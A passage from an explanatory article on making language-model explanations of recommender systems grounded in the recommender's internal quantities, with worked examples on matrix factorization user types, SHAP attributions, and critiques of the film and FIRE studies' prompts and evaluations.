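# Grounding language-model explanations in a model's internal structure, and the problem of generic explanations

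## What a grounded explanation is and how it differs from a generic one

Machine-learning models, whether they recommend films or answer questions in a chat window, produce their outputs by doing arithmetic on numbers that people cannot easily read. One way to make such a model understandable is to give some of those numbers to a language model and ask for an explanation in ordinary prose. The explanation is nearly always fluent, but its fluency doesn't show how much it depends on the numbers. This problem arises both in explainable recommendation, which tries to give users reasons for the items a system suggests, and in the study of what goes on inside language models. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other.

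Suppose a streaming service recommends *Iron Man* to a viewer. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, print an explanation that a language model wrote for this very film, working from a recommender's own internal factors: it "combines high-octane action with thoughtful storytelling", and so suits people who like both thrilling adventures and stories with deep themes. Now compare an invented one:

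> The system treats your taste as 70 percent that of viewers who like war films and heist films and 30 percent that of viewers who like slow psychological dramas. It predicts that the war-and-heist viewers would give *Iron Man* 4.6 stars and the drama viewers 3.4. The weighted average gives you a predicted rating of about 4.2, and the system recommends films above 4.

A reader of the invented text learns which quantities produced the recommendation and how they combined. She can also work out what the system would do in a case she has not seen. For example, a viewer with the opposite leaning, 20 percent war-and-heist and 80 percent drama, would get 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 3.64, and no recommendation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) states the general principle that an explanation that matches the model should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The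 sentence about thoughtful storytelling does not help the reader make such predictions. It would suit almost any viewer and, with the title changed, many other films.

An explanation is *grounded* if the model's internal quantities determine its content, so that different quantities would have led to a different text. An explanation is *generic* if it would be equally acceptable for many other items, users or inputs.

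### The models and the numbers

The *explained model* is the model whose output or internal state is being explained, here the recommender. The *writing model* is the language model that writes the explanation. In recommendation, the two are usually separate programs, and the writing model has only the information about the recommender that somebody gives it. When the explained model is itself a language model, the writing model may be a copy of it.

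Many recommenders start from a *user-item rating matrix*, a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a rating wherever a user has given one. Most cells are empty, since nobody has seen more than a sliver of the catalogue, and the recommender's job is to fill them in. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) describes the standard way of doing so, matrix factorization. The method gives each user a short list of k numbers and each item another list of k numbers, then predicts a rating by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up:

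predicted rating = u₁i₁ + u₂i₂ + … + uₖiₖ

The *Iron Man* example has k = 2. The viewer's list is (0.7, 0.3), the film's is (4.6, 3.4), and the sum is 4.24.

Each of the k dimensions is a *latent factor*. Training finds factors that reproduce the known ratings well, but these factors need not mean anything. Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Explainable Recommendation*, give this as the reason such models are hard to explain. The invented explanation therefore simplifies by already having names for its two factors, "war films and heist films" and "slow psychological dramas". In a real system, a person or a language model has to come up with those names.

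An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model learns to represent something, such as a user, a film or a word. The pair (0.7, 0.3) is a very small user embedding. Neural recommenders learn embeddings with dozens or hundreds of entries, and a single entry generally has no interpretable meaning.

A *feature attribution* is a number that measures how much one input feature changed one prediction. For a predicted rating of *Iron Man*, the attributions might be +0.4 stars for the genre and −0.1 for the year of release. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024) names two widely used frameworks for producing such explanations, LIME and SHAP. Both can work without any knowledge of the model's internal design.

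A language model is a neural network that converts its input words into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and converts the result back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the numbers in the middle *activations*. Here, an activation means the vector at one layer and one position in the text.

### Plausible, faithful, informative

An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a reader, and *faithful* to the degree that it matches what the explained model actually computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on this distinction after finding that many authors conflated the two. They worried about a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the program reached it. They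 also doubted that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever be found, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They therefore called for assessing faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

Language models can produce plausible explanations without access to any model's internals. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes this ability largely to training on a wide range of human writing and then on human feedback. The paper reproduces an example in which a model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. The model answered yes, on the grounds that throw-ins are common in football. When the two answer options were swapped, it answered no, on the grounds that midfielders like Silva do not typically take them. Each argument is plausible on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options,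 which was the only thing that had changed.

Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that researchers measure it by asking people for ratings or by comparing the text with explanations that people wrote. Neither method works for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because someone who already understood the model would not need one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

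Informativeness is a third property, and a faithful explanation can lack it. For example, "We recommended this film because its predicted score was high" accurately describes what the recommender did, but it is equally true of every recommendation the system has made. Zhang and Chen remark that this is hardly an acceptable explanation to give a user.

A true statement can be weakened and stay true. If the war-and-heist group's 4.6 stars decided the recommendation of *Iron Man*, then it is also true that some group of viewers likes the film, that the film suits the viewer's taste in some respect, and that the system had a reason for recommending it. Each statement is less likely to be wrong than the one before, but also rules out less. Truth alone is therefore a poor target for a writing model, because a model rewarded only for avoiding errors can earn full credit with sentences too vague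 to be proven wrong.

### Generic text and confabulation

A *confabulation* is a specific claim in an explanation that is false of the case described. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, in which a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris". *Casino Royale* is not set in Paris, as anyone can check against the film.

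Generic text is too vague to be wrong, whereas the confabulation makes a specific claim that is false. A fact-checker who goes through an explanation line by line will therefore find the Paris error but pass "high-octane action with thoughtful storytelling". Telling the writing model to be more specific may simply replace generic text with confabulation if the model has no further details to draw on. A single explanation can have both problems, with one invented detail in a paragraph of filler.

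Neither failure is quite the same as being unfaithful. In another *Bourne Identity* example from Maes and colleagues, the explanation given for recommending the film is that it is a spy film like the James Bond and *Mission Impossible* films the user enjoys. This is specific and true of the film, but the recommender in their example uses collaborative filtering, which relies on other users' ratings, so it did not compute the resemblance between the films. Their corrected version keeps all the detail but changes the reason to say that users who liked those spy films also liked this one.

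### How much a statement rules out

Informativeness has a simple measure. Take a pool of cases and let μ(c) be the share of them of which a statement c is true. Then

I(c) = −log₂ μ(c)

in units of bits, which is the definition that Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives for accounts of activations, here with the logarithm to base 2. A statement true of every case scores zero. Each further bit means that the statement is true of half as many cases.

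Suppose the pool is 1,000 user-item pairs, each made up of a viewer and a film the system recommended to them. The counts below are invented.

| Statement | Pairs of which it is true | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| The film's predicted score was high | 1,000 | 0 bits |
| The film has memorable characters | 900 | 0.15 bits |
| The viewer likes action and the film has plenty of it | 600 | 0.74 bits |
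| War-and-heist viewers make up over two-thirds of the viewer's profile and would give the film at least 4.5 stars | 8 | 6.97 bits |

The arithmetic for the last two rows is −log₂(0.6) ≈ 0.74 bits and −log₂(0.008) ≈ 6.97 bits. Picking out one pair from the thousand would take −log₂(0.001) ≈ 9.97 bits. So the statement about the viewer's profile provides most of the information needed, leaving eight candidates, while the remark about action leaves 600.

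The bits of independent statements add up, so we can calculate how little length helps. Ten independent remarks, each true of 900 pairs like the one about memorable characters, total about 1.5 bits and still fit some 349 pairs. In practice they would rule out fewer pairs, because a film that fits one compliment tends to fit others.

The score depends on the pool. The statement "this is a superhero film" rules out many films in a general catalogue but none in a catalogue of superhero films. Someone also has to decide which cases a statement is true of. That is easy for a claim about a weight or a score but hard for "thoughtful storytelling", which a generous reader will accept as true of nearly anything.

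The formula also doesn't measure whether the statement is true of the case at hand. A confabulation that fits eight other pairs scores the same 6.97 bits, and a claim that fits no pair scores infinity. Informativeness is therefore useful only when a statement has already passed a check for truth.

A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The number of letters in the film's title and the month in which the viewer joined would together narrow down the candidates without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A grounded explanation has to be specific about the quantities that produced the output.

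### From templates to language models

The earliest recommenders were fairly easy to explain because describing the method also gave a reason for the recommendation. If a system suggested products similar to ones a customer had liked, it could tell the customer so. Latent factor models, which became prominent in the late 2000s, predicted ratings better, but describing how they worked no longer gave the customer a reason. Zhang and Chen describe a 2014 method that addressed this by aligning the latent dimensions with explicit product features. It inserted a chosen feature into a fixed template saying that the customer "might be interested in" that feature, "on which this product performs well". The wording was stiff, but the feature came from the model. Templates took a lot of manual work, though, and could express only what their designers had foreseen, as *Generate Natural Language Explanations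 for Recommendation* (2021) notes.

From about 2017, researchers trained neural networks on customer reviews to write free-form explanations for recommendations. *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), a survey, classes such text as post-hoc, meaning that a separate process composes it after the recommendation is made. Reviews were also awkward training data, because much of what people write in them explains nothing. In the sample that Zhang and Chen print, for a book about a dog, more than half the text is about a reviewer's own Labrador and husky. *Graph-based Extractive Explainer for Recommendations* (2022) warned that generators of this kind could produce "overly generic" explanations.

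Large language models removed the stiffness altogether. Few researchers used them to explain recommendations at first. Said searched the computing literature from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and only six of the 232 results used a language model for this purpose. Said thought the resulting texts justified a recommendation from the user's side and did not analyse the algorithm. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that prompting alone often yields poor and weakly personalized explanations. Putting the recommender's own factors or attributions into the prompt is an attempt to restore the link to the recommender that the old templates had.

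Research on language models' internals reached a similar point independently. According to Šekrst and Geld, researchers first automated the labelling of individual neurons in 2023, on GPT-2. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a copy of a language model to write English descriptions of whole activations (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

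## Describing the factors of a recommender in a prompt

The film study by Manderlier and colleagues is a favourable case for putting a recommender's factors into a prompt. Its factors are meaningful before they reach a language model, and every prediction is a sum that a reader could check by hand. If the explanations are still generic, obscure numbers can't be the reason.

### A recommender made of user types

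The recommender uses bounded simplex-structured matrix factorization, which Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron describe in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022). The method starts from a matrix X with a row for each film and a column for each user, and approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices:

X ≈ WH

W has a row for each film and a column for each of r factors. H has a row for each factor and a column for each user. Ordinary matrix factorization lets these entries take any value, but the bounded method imposes two constraints:

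- Every entry of W lies within the rating range, for example 1 to 5.
- The entries in each column of H are non-negative and sum to one.

Every entry in a column of W is a possible rating, so the column can stand for an imaginary viewer who has rated every film. Manderlier and colleagues call this viewer a *user type*. Each column of H gives the weights of the types in one real user's mixture. These weights sum to one, so the predicted rating is a weighted average of the types' ratings, as in the invented *Iron Man* explanation, and always falls between the lowest and highest of them.

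Nonnegative matrix factorization, an older, related method that only forbids negative entries, can learn a factor containing a film rating of 0.3 or 7, which no viewer could give. Vu Thanh and colleagues illustrate the difference with images of handwritten digits. With ten factors, the nonnegative method learned fragments of digits, while the bounded method learned shapes that mostly look like whole digits and rebuilt an 8 by blending a 5, a 3 and a slanted 1. By analogy, the film recommender's factors should resemble whole viewers more than single aspects of taste.

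The constraints did not reduce accuracy on film ratings. Vu Thanh and colleagues tested the method on a million ratings from the public MovieLens collection and measured the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of a prediction error in stars. With 10 factors, the error was 0.86 for the bounded method and 0.87 for both nonnegative and unconstrained factorization. With 100 factors, where a flexible model starts to fit noise, the error was 0.89 for the bounded method, 0.92 for nonnegative factorization and 0.99 for unconstrained factorization.

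A description of a factor is of little use if the factor is an accident of the fitting, and in many factorizations quite different factors give identical predictions. Suppose two types of viewer rate a film 4 and 3, and a particular viewer is 70 percent the first type and 30 percent the second. The predicted rating is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7. If the types instead rate the film 4.5 and 2.5, and the viewer's mixture is 60 and 40 percent, the prediction is still 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.7. The same adjustment for every film and every viewer would leave all the predictions unchanged, but the types would have more extreme tastes and would be described differently.

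The rating bounds can prevent this. If the two types rate another film 5 and 3, moving them apart in the same way would require ratings of 6 and 2, and 6 is off the scale. Vu Thanh and colleagues proved that the factors are unique if enough entries of W are at the ends of the scale and H contains enough zeros, suitably spread. Their proof assumes that no ratings are missing, but about 71 percent of the cells in the film study were empty, so the theorem does not guarantee that the study's five user types were the only ones that would have fitted.

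### Fitting the model to 100 films

Manderlier and colleagues chose 100 popular films from a larger MovieLens collection, favouring recent ones and taking at most one from any series. They then asked 440 students and staff at their university to rate ten films each, and added these 4,400 ratings to those of some 135,000 MovieLens users. The full matrix held about 3.9 million ratings. They tried three values of r:

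| User types | Error on training ratings | Error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Using three types predicted held-out ratings best, but the researchers chose five as a compromise, to have a manageable number of distinct types to describe. The held-out ratings came only from users with more than ten ratings, which excludes all 440 participants. The error of 0.85 therefore applies to MovieLens users, and the researchers report no equivalent figure for the participants, who read the explanations.

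The system then recommended three films to each participant, drawn at random from a pool of up to 20 with predicted ratings of at least 4. A film's chance of being drawn was proportional to its predicted rating. Random drawing raised the number of different films recommended across the study from 56 to 95. It also made each person's recommendations depend largely on chance, since a film with a predicted rating of 4.8 was only 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as one with a predicted 4.0. The weighted average explains why a film entered the pool but not why it was drawn ahead of the others.

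### Describing the types

The writing model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Manderlier and colleagues preferred to six other open-weight models. In the first stage, the model turned each column of W into a description. The input for each type was its complete column, listing all 100 films in order of predicted rating with their French titles, scores and genres. The researchers instructed the model to write no more than 100 words per description, avoid anything too obvious or too general, concentrate on what set the types apart, and never claim that a type likes a film it rates below 4.

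The model produced five characters:

| User type | Films named in the description | Taste described |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Enthusiast | *Saving Private Ryan*, *Braveheart*, *Zootopia* | Intense, action-packed drama with serious themes |
| Thought Provoker | *Parasite*, *Fight Club* | Dark psychological stories about the human condition |
| Nostalgic Visionary | *Aladdin*, *Twelve Monkeys* | Timeless stories with memorable visuals |
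| Thrill Seeker | *Terminator*, *Gone Girl* | High-energy stories with complex characters |
| Dark Explorer | *Joker*, *Pulp Fiction* | Dark, unconventional stories with action and intellectual engagement |

Reducing a column of 100 ratings to 40 or 50 words already loses a good deal of information, and the descriptions overlap. The Epic Enthusiast and the Thrill Seeker both want action and high energy, while the Thought Provoker and the Dark Explorer both want dark films about human nature. The descriptions also leave out anything that each type dislikes.

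The instructions probably made this worse, even though they called for distinctive descriptions. The films a type rates highest are not necessarily the ones that set it apart, especially in a catalogue chosen for popularity. If one type rates a film 4.7 and the other four rate it 4.6, the film sits near the top of the type's list but barely distinguishes the type. A film that the type rates 3.9 and the others rate 2.8 distinguishes the type far better, but it sits further down the list, and the instructions forbid describing it as a film the type likes because its rating is below 4. Listing films by how much the type's ratings differ from the other types' would have put the more distinctive films first.

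Manderlier and colleagues judged the descriptions by qualities such as coherence and distinctiveness. They report no test of whether a person could predict the type's ratings from the description alone. Such a test would have shown how much of the information in the column the description kept.

An earlier method builds rules into the training instead of naming the factors afterwards. In *The FacT*, Tao, Jia and colleagues (2019) argued that factors learned without rules are hard to explain with rules later. Their system extracts product features from customer reviews and builds a tree that sorts users by how often they mention each feature, with a separate branch for those who never mention it. Users on the same branch share the same latent factors, and a similar tree sorts the items. The path through the tree supplies the reason for a recommendation, for example that a restaurant matches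 the customer's "preference on burger and cleanness". The wording comes from a template, but the named features did decide which factors the system used. The method needs written reviews, so it can't be used on data that contains only star ratings.

### Explaining one recommendation

In the second stage, the writing model explained a particular film to a particular person. The researchers wrote three versions of the prompt. The *history-based* version gave the titles and genres of the film and of the films the person had rated at least 4. The *model-based* version described the factorization, including that a score is a weighted average over user types. The *combined* version included both.

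The paper lists the inputs to the history-based prompt. For the model-based prompt, labeled "user types + latent weights", it prints the fixed instructions but not the data that went with them for a given viewer and film. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the writing model received the viewer's five weights, the film's five type ratings, the type descriptions or some combination, though it refers readers to a public repository for the prompts and code. Without the type ratings, the writing model's account of which types had raised the score would be a guess.

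Suppose that it received everything. Here is an invented film with ratings from the five types, and two viewers who lean towards different types:

| User type | Type's rating | Viewer A: weight × rating | Viewer B: weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Enthusiast | 4.6 | 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76 | 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46 |
| Thought Provoker | 4.1 | 0.1 × 4.1 = 0.41 | 0.1 × 4.1 = 0.41 |
| Nostalgic Visionary | 3.9 | 0.1 × 3.9 = 0.39 | 0.1 × 3.9 = 0.39 |
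| Thrill Seeker | 4.4 | 0.1 × 4.4 = 0.44 | 0.6 × 4.4 = 2.64 |
| Dark Explorer | 3.2 | 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32 | 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32 |
| **Predicted rating** | | **4.32** | **4.22** |

Both viewers have the film in their pool, with nearly the same score, but for different reasons. If the Epic Enthusiast's rating fell by one star, viewer A's prediction would drop to 3.72 and A would lose the recommendation, while viewer B's prediction would drop only to 4.12. If the Thrill Seeker's rating fell by one star instead, B would lose the recommendation and A would keep it.

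The sentence "You'll enjoy its mix of gripping action and deep characters" suits viewer A, because the Epic Enthusiast likes action-packed drama, and viewer B, because the Thrill Seeker likes action and complex characters. It would also suit a viewer C who is 60 percent Dark Explorer, because that type's description mentions action and intellectual engagement. But C's predicted rating is 3.62, too low for the system to recommend the film.

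The numbers would support something much more specific. Viewer A's explanation could be:

> Your ratings mostly resemble those of viewers who love war epics like *Saving Private Ryan*, and those viewers would give this film 4.6 stars. Fans of darker films like *Joker* would give it 3.2, but they make up just a tenth of your profile.

Viewer B's would name *Terminator* and 4.4 stars instead.

Sometimes, and perhaps often with popular films, a general explanation would be the accurate one. If all five types gave a film 4.5, everybody's prediction would be 4.5 whatever their weights, and the reason for it would be that viewers of every type like the film. Even in the example above, a viewer divided equally among the types would get 4.04, so A's taste adds only 0.28 stars. In such cases, a faithful explanation would describe the film as a general favourite rather than as one whose deep characters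 suit the reader.

### How the instructions remove the reason

The published samples of model-based text resemble the sentence about gripping action much more than the explanation for viewer A. They describe *Forrest Gump* as having "deep characters and surprising twists" and *Jurassic Park* as offering epic action with "deeper reflections on human ambition". The samples include some details about the films, such as the historical events in *Forrest Gump*, but a language model could supply these from its general knowledge of a famous title. None of the three samples in the paper includes anything the recommender had computed about the reader's taste.

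Manderlier and colleagues did not vary their instructions one at a time, so we can only infer which ones caused this. The most likely cause is the instruction to highlight "broad trends" and not to link the recommendation to a single user type, which is repeated later as a call for a mix of preferences. One type supplies 60 percent of viewer A's profile, so the single-type explanation is the accurate one. A writing model that has to blend five overlapping descriptions will tend to keep what they share, which here is intensity, depth and strong stories. Such a blend is least accurate for users who have zero weight on several types, the same users the uniqueness theorem favours.

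The ban on mentioning "user type weightings" removes the other half of the reason. The ban was sensible, since most people picking a film do not want to read about matrix factorization. But its wording does not distinguish a technical term from the information the term conveys, so a writing model that applies the ban broadly might leave out both "you are 60 percent Epic Enthusiast" and "your ratings resemble those of people who love war epics".

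Another line in the prompt asked the writing model to prefer thematic, tonal, stylistic or emotional similarities over mere genre overlap. The matrices contain only ratings, and the first stage added only titles and genres, so anything thematic has to come from the model's own knowledge of the films. A reader would find this harder to check than a genre. The same line appears in the history-based prompt, where it makes more sense because the new film can be compared with films the person liked.

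The researchers tried to prevent generic text by telling the model to "Avoid robotic or generic phrasing" and that the recommendation should *feel* meaningful. These are requests about style, and the writing model can satisfy them by choosing livelier adjectives. The printed instructions don't give it another viewer or film to compare with. Oshchepkov and Tommasel report a related effect in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*. When they told models to write in the voice of a critic, a language-model judge rated the explanations as more persuasive but slightly less transparent.

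The two-sentence limit seems comparatively harmless. The explanation for viewer A fits within it, and texts from the history-based prompt named particular films from each person's history under the same limit. However, the history-based explanation of *Iron Man* uses the same stock phrase, "a complex character and deeper themes", to justify comparing the film to *Gone Girl* and *Batman*, two titles taken from a participant's own ratings.

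Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026) took nearly the opposite approach to prompting in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*. Their system recommends restaurants and other businesses on the review site Yelp, and its predictions depend on learned weights for related businesses. The prompt names the highest-weighted of these businesses and the features that made them important. Their published templates require the model writing the explanation to first list the restaurants and features it will use, all taken from the prompt, and to mention no others. A simple program can check this list before the system removes it and shows the user the remaining text. In the fullest version, further calls to a language model score each draft and heavily penalise any unsupported claim.

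Restricting the evidence a model can use makes invention harder, but the explanation can still be generic. A model could list three restaurants correctly and then write that they all offer a great atmosphere. In an experiment with 1,363 people, Leng and colleagues found that readers rated explanations written under such a restriction higher than those based on product similarity, social connections, or feature attributions that a language model had put into words. They caution that the alternatives differed in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of restricting the evidence.

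### What readers thought of the film explanations

Manderlier and colleagues divided their 440 raters evenly into four groups. One group saw recommendations with only a synopsis, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. The 326 people who finished this phase judged three films each, for a total of 978 evaluations. Those who saw explanations also rated their agreement with seven statements about the explanations on a five-point scale. The median answer was 4, or "somewhat agree", for every statement in all three of these groups.

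The researchers compared the groups using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether some groups rank higher than would be expected by chance. Where it found a difference, they used Dunn's test to find which pairs of groups differed.

| What participants rated | Kruskal–Wallis p | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the film | 0.643 | Not tested further |
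| I understand why the system recommended this film | 0.041 | History-based above model-based |
| I understand broadly how the system works | 0.027 | History-based above model-based |
| I can make an informed decision | 0.001 | Model-based and history-based above combined |
| I can tell whether I would like the film | 0.008 | History-based above combined |
| I am more likely to watch the film | 0.208 | Not tested further |
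| I trust the system more | 0.078 | Not tested further |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | 0.001 | Model-based and history-based above combined |

Every significant difference was negligible or small by the conventional thresholds for Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random answer from one group is higher than one from another, minus the chance that it is lower. The differences in transparency are also the least secure statistically. Testing eight questions raises the chance of a false positive, and a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, which neither transparency question meets. Each person's three answers are also likely to resemble each other, so the 978 evaluations provide less evidence than evaluations from 978 different people would.

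The recommender did not compare the new film with the ones a person had liked, so the history-based text gave a reason that the system had not used. Readers still found it slightly more transparent, though the difference may not be real. Manderlier and colleagues suggest that familiar titles made the text easier to relate to. A separate experiment is consistent with this suggestion. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, by Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, compared generic and contextualized film explanations among 759 people. Feuerriegel reports that the contextualized ones better met users' cognitive and affective needs.

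Readers' answers about whether they learned how the system works are hard to trust. The instructions had forbidden the writing model to mention the factorization or the weights, so the model-based text gave readers almost no way to learn this. The typical reader still somewhat agreed that they had learned it. The rating measured whether readers felt they understood, and a weak reason can also give them that feeling.

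The free-text comments were more critical than the ratings. Several people in the model-based group welcomed the explanations, and some found them more enticing than the synopsis. But many called the wording generic, emotional or vague, and some pointed out that it could apply to any film or any user. They noticed this after reading only three explanations each, all addressed to themselves. The ratings could not capture this complaint because none of the seven statements was about whether the text would fit another film or person. There is no count of the comments in the paper, so it is unclear how common the complaint was.

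The other two groups had different complaints. Readers of the history-based text liked seeing films they knew, but they found the justifications shallow and kept seeing the same titles, which was hard to avoid with only ten ratings per person. In the combined group, several people could not see how the recommended film related to the ones it supposedly resembled. That may explain why the combined text, which drew on the most information, received the lowest satisfaction ratings.

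The study's setting was narrow. All the participants came from one French-speaking university, and the 100 films were popular, so many participants would have known them already and could read a synopsis of any they didn't know. People might read the reasons more closely if the recommendation were for an unfamiliar job or course. The paper calls the model-based strategy the most faithful of the three, but it bases this on what went into the prompt, and the study had no condition in which the writing model received another viewer's factors. If participants had rated those explanations just as highly, their approval of the originals could not have depended on the factors being their own.

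## Turning feature attributions into sentences

A language model had to invent names for the film recommender's five factors. Many other models use inputs that people can already understand, such as the length of a loan or a student's past exam failures. For these models, a researcher can calculate how much each input changed a prediction, ask a language model to describe the resulting table in words, and check the description against the table.

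### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The usual tool for making such tables is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

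Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in a set S have their actual values and the other features vary as they do across other cases. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes, over every order in which one could reveal the features to the model.

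Suppose a system predicts the chance that a guest will like a hotel from two features: the guest often writes about wanting quiet, and reviewers praise the hotel's soundproofing. Here are two invented models:

| Features revealed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| Guest wants quiet | 56% | 68% |
| Hotel has good soundproofing | 70% | 82% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

In model 1, revealing the guest's wish first lowers the prediction by 4 points, and revealing the soundproofing then raises it by 34. In the other order, the soundproofing adds 10 points and the wish adds 20. The SHAP values average the two orders, giving (−4 + 20)/2 = +8 for the wish and (34 + 10)/2 = +22 for the soundproofing. They sum to 30, the number of points by which the prediction exceeds the average.

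Model 2 also gives +8 and +22, in either order. In model 2 the wish for quiet adds 8 points whatever the hotel is like, but in model 1 it adds points only if the hotel is quiet. The explanation "you want quiet, and this hotel is quiet" is therefore right for model 1 but wrong for model 2, and a writing model given only the SHAP values can't determine which model it is explaining.

### From reviews to a prompt

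Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, built a recommender around SHAP values. They objected to the common practice of training a generator to imitate customer reviews, which produces lines such as "the pool is nice". Their data were reviews of hotels on TripAdvisor, films and television on Amazon, and restaurants on Yelp, about two million in all. The system works as follows:

1. A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, reads each training review and infers what the customer needed and which feature of the item met or failed that need. From "nice selection of hot and cold dishes", for example, it infers a desire for variety in dining and the feature "diverse food offerings".
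2. A clustering algorithm groups similar phrases, with needs and features kept apart. After tuning, the researchers used 52 clusters for hotels and 90 for each of the other two datasets.
3. Each user and item gets two numbers per cluster: how often their reviews mention it, and the sum of the ratings in those reviews.
4. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative.
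5. SHAP scores the inputs, and the system keeps the top K by size, whether positive or negative.
6. The language model names each cluster from the five phrases nearest its centre.
7. The writing model receives up to five of these names and the predicted class, and writes 20 to 30 words.

Using readable features hardly reduced accuracy. FIRE's weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73 on TripAdvisor, 0.72 on Amazon and 0.65 on Yelp, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best earlier system on each dataset.

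The explanations lose detail well before the last step. The extraction prompt includes an instruction not to "just describe what was mentioned" and gives umbrellas and a fire alarm as examples of what to avoid. Training then uses about 256,000 hotel reviews. If each review yields one need, the average cluster holds nearly 5,000 needs, and its name has to fit them all. The name also does not show whether the number of mentions or the sum of the ratings mattered.

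The prompt in the final step leaves out the sign and size of every SHAP value. Suppose the system predicts a positive opinion, with SHAP values of +0.15 for staff service, −0.12 for soundproofing and +0.05 for breakfast. The writing model receives only the three feature names, the word "positive" and an instruction to be enthusiastic. It may well praise the soundproofing, which was the main feature counting against the hotel.

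The prompt also requires the writing model to explain how a feature meets a need. SHAP values don't contain that link, as the two hotel models show, so the writing model has to supply it. One of the failures that Sani and colleagues print is an explanation that matches "reliable service and spacious bathrooms" to a guest's expectation of "satisfying food variety".

The explanations also repeat the same few features. Of the 15 hotel explanations in the paper, seven mention "reliable service" and five an "attentive concierge". The sample is small and includes deliberately chosen failures, but the way SHAP works gives good reason to expect this pattern. SHAP measures a feature's effect relative to the average prediction over all cases. If good service strongly raises predictions, it will rank near the top for most recommended hotels, because hotels with bad service are rarely recommended. Service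 may truly be the main reason for each recommendation, but citing it doesn't tell the guest why the system chose this hotel over the next one.

### What FIRE's scores measure

Sani and colleagues set five criteria for an explanation. The table compares FIRE with PRAG, the strongest earlier system, which bases its text on sentences retrieved from past reviews. Scores are for TripAdvisor, Amazon and Yelp, in that order.

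| Criterion | Test | FIRE | PRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a need of the user | Match with the need in the user's own review | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.48, 0.50 |
| Mentions a feature of the item | Match with the feature in that review | 0.24, 0.50, 0.26 | 0.22, 0.36, 0.29 |
| Connects the two | A language model judges the structure | Charts only | Charts only |
| Has a tone that fits the predicted rating | A sentiment classifier scores the text | Charts only | Charts only |
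| Varies between cases | Share of sentences that are unique | 0.99, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.77 |

The other earlier systems did much worse, matching the user's need in 24 to 37 percent of cases and the item's feature in 13 to 20 percent.

None of the five tests compares the text with the SHAP values. The two matching tests use a review the person wrote about the item, so they reward a correct guess about what the person would care about. A faithful explanation would fail these tests if the recommender relied on something else. The matching is also lenient, because the language model that does it accepts a need or feature that the text only implies, and an explanation that lists four broad virtues has four chances to match.

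The uniqueness score has a similar weakness. The three positive restaurant explanations printed in the paper all describe "well-prepared" food for a diner who wants it to be "satisfying". They count as three unique sentences, although they make practically the same claim.

Eighteen people also rated the language model's work on a five-point scale. The average was 4.1 for extracting needs and features, 4.5 for judging matches and 4.3 for judging structure. These ratings support using a language model for those subtasks, but the raters did not compare FIRE's explanations with those of other systems.

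### Checking sign, rank and value

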